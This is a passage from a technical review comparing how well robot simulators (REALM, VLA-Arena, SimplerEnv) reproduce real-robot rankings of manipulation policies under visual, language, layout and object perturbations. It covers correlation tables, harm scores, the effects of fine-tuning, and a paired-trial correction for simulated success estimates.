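| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | — | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

REALM agrees best with real-robot results on average, but not for every kind of perturbation. VLA-Arena reproduces the real-robot ranking of policies exactly for reworded instructions but not at all for visual changes. SimplerEnv agrees least overall, but it is the only benchmark that correctly ranks GR00T N1.7 first under visual changes. The other two rank $\pi_{0.5}$ first, which is the best policy on real robots under the remaining three kinds of perturbation.

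With only five policies, a random order would reach a $\rho$ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real order is also uncertain, because each policy's real rate under one kind of perturbation comes from only about 45 episodes. The margin of error for the difference between two policies is therefore up to about 21 points. REALM's highest MMRV, 0.046 for visual changes, implies that any two policies it misorders have real rates within about 12 points of each other, so more real trials might show that it ordered some of them correctly. SimplerEnv's MMRV of 0.226 for language is harder to dismiss, because it requires at least one misordered pair with a real gap of about 23 points or more.

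SimplerEnv agreed much better with real-robot results in its original validation. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* reports strong correlations over more than 1,500 paired evaluations, and finds that the simulator reflects individual policies' sensitivity to visual and other shifts. But the policies tested were older, and one was a checkpoint from the very beginning of training. Including such a weak policy widens the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

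In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues point out another limitation of SimplerEnv, which pastes a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects. This works for a fixed camera but not for a moving wrist camera, which many recent policies depend on.

### Which perturbations do the most harm

The nine-task study also tests whether each simulator gets the order of perturbations right. For a policy's success rate $S_d$ under perturbation kind $d$, it defines a harm score

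$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are that policy's best and worst rates over the kinds tested. The mildest kind scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. Averaged over the five policies, the scores are:

| Setting | Vision | Language | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
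| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SimplerEnv | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | — |

REALM ranks perturbations by harm in the same order as real-robot tests, though it overstates the harm from reworded instructions. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt every policy more than unfamiliar objects did, whereas unfamiliar objects did more harm on real robots.

This score compares the relative harm of perturbations, but it doesn't test retention. A policy with success rates of 80%, 75%, 70% and 60% gets the scores 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and so does a policy with rates of 50%, 49.5%, 49% and 48%, which the same perturbations barely affect. The formula also always gives each policy's mildest perturbation a 0 and its most harmful a 1, so a simulator that identifies those two out of four kinds gets half of the values exactly right.

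### Recommended changes to simulation

The study makes four recommendations, with uneven evidence:

- Make the simulator look and behave realistically. REALM does best, but the three simulators differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of realism alone. In a related check, replacing a banana with corn, a carrot or three other foods changed success rates but not the order of the policies. This suggests that small differences between simulated and real objects matter less than the simulator itself, although the check covers one task.
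- Match the severity of simulated perturbations to their real effects. The simulators with more realistic harm scores also rank policies better, but there are only three of them.
- Move the objects that the robot must handle. REALM's original layout test changed only the surrounding objects, which a policy with a memorized target position could ignore. The researchers replaced it but don't report how much this change alone improved agreement.
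- Fine-tune each policy briefly in the simulator before testing it there. This is the only recommendation with a before-and-after measurement.

Fine-tuning in REALM had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policy order, $\rho$ | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Policy success rates, $r$ | 0.785 | 0.878 |
| Policy order, MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Harm scores, $\rho$ | 0.924 | 0.955 |
| Harm scores, $r$ | 0.875 | 0.970 |
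| Harm scores, average error | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Fine-tuning is meant to make simulated images and movements familiar to the policy, so that its failures come from the perturbation rather than from the simulator. After fine-tuning, the $\pi$ models' success rates fell on some tasks, such as stacking a cube. Simulated and real results agreed best with ten demonstrations per task. With twenty, the simulated ranking of policies still matched the real one fairly well, but the harm scores agreed with reality less than before any fine-tuning. The researchers chose the number of demonstrations using the same real results they used to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller with new policies.

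Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit from light training on simulated data that excluded the test scenes. Their system turns short videos of real rooms into simulated ones. Across 600 real episodes, simulated and real scores had an average correlation of 0.83. They compared fine-tuned policies in simulation with the original policies on the robot. This comparison can work for ranking policies, but it's risky for perturbation tests, because fine-tuning can change a policy's weaknesses. In Ide and colleagues' experiments, for example, narrow fine-tuning sharply reduced success on moved targets.

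### Do perturbed scores rank policies better?

A perturbed score might predict real performance better than a clean one because it exposes memorized positions. Ide and colleagues tested this in SimplerEnv with five trained models and 3,876 episodes, comparing the models' rankings on standard and on moved positions with published real-robot results. Each ranking agreed with the real one on eight of the ten pairs of models. MMRV was 0.064 for standard positions and 0.056 for moved positions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.10.

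Moved positions therefore showed no advantage, but five models are too few to rule one out. The published real-robot tests presumably used ordinary object positions. A moved-position score would be more likely to help predict how policies handle moved objects on a real robot, but this comparison didn't measure that.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares three policies in matched simulated and real scenes, with and without changes to the target or location, running 30 episodes per policy and condition in each setting. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and reality in all four matched conditions. Perturbations also changed the scores in the same direction in both settings, except in one case where the real rate was already zero. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot, but the simulated and real rates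 of safety violations had a correlation of only 0.09.

A high correlation between policies' overall scores in simulation and on real robots doesn't validate a simulator's perturbation tests. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking tasks, but it tests lighting, joint noise and blocked cameras in a separate analysis in simulation. Overall agreement can also hide differences between tasks. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), three policies for a humanoid robot rank in the same overall order in simulation and reality, but two of them swap ranks on carrying a cup.

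### Where the disagreement comes from

A simulator can differ from a real robot in rendering, contact physics, camera noise and controller timing. Each difference should distort some perturbation results more than others.

| Source | What the simulator gets wrong | Perturbations it should affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Materials, shadows and reflected light | Lighting, textures, backgrounds |
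| Contact | Slipping, bending and grip | Mass, friction, size, new objects |
| Camera noise | Grain, blur, exposure and faulty depth readings | Sensor noise, dim light, camera changes |
| Controller timing | Delays and how closely the arm follows commands | Command delays, starting poses, changes during a task |

These are expectations, not measured effects. For example, no paired test described here varied command delays. The paired results also don't always match them. Lighting had one of the higher $R^2$ values in THE COLOSSEUM's real tests, although coloured light changed the objects' appearance considerably. The low value for camera pose is a better match, since PerAct needs accurate depth and calibration, but with so few trials it could have other causes.

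Rendering errors can exaggerate or hide a perturbation's effect. A policy trained on real images may barely recognize the simulated scene, so a small change in the light is enough to make it fail. If it already fails without the change, the perturbation can't lower its success rate any further. To check for such errors, Sedlacek and colleagues replayed one robot movement in both the real and simulated settings, compared which parts of the image $\pi_0$ attended to, and found a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. This is encouraging, but a policy can attend to the same places and still move differently.

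Developers can reduce controller errors by replaying real commands in the simulator and adjusting the simulator until its arm follows the recorded path. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* tunes the arm's stiffness and damping this way. A replayed grasp that had missed a can succeeded after tuning. For REALM, Sedlacek and colleagues fitted 14 values for joint friction and inertia using only three recorded trajectories. That fit may not be accurate when a perturbation sends the arm into an unusual pose.

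Contact is harder to correct because friction and weight distribution are hard to measure. SimplerEnv assigns each object a friction value based on its material and usually assumes uniform density. Soft objects need a different kind of simulator. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) builds one and reports close agreement between simulated and real results on three tasks that involve both soft and rigid objects, with trials starting from matched positions.

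Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that policies that generate actions from random numbers may act differently in two runs from the same scene. Its method uses a small set of paired trials to correct a large simulated test. In its simplest form, the estimate of real success is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - s_j),$$

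where $s$ and $r$ are simulated and real outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure), $N$ is the number of simulated episodes and $n$ the number of pairs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated episodes with dim light. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 28 times on the robot, so the correction is −16 points and the estimate is 54%.

The benefit of adding simulated episodes depends on how often the paired outcomes match. If eight trials succeed only in simulation and the rest match, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 14 from the 50 real trials alone. If ten trials succeed only in simulation and two succeed only on the robot, the correction is the same but the margin is about 13 points, so the 2,000 simulated episodes barely reduce it. The correction also applies only to the condition tested in the paired trials, so a correction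 for dim light doesn't apply to a moved camera.
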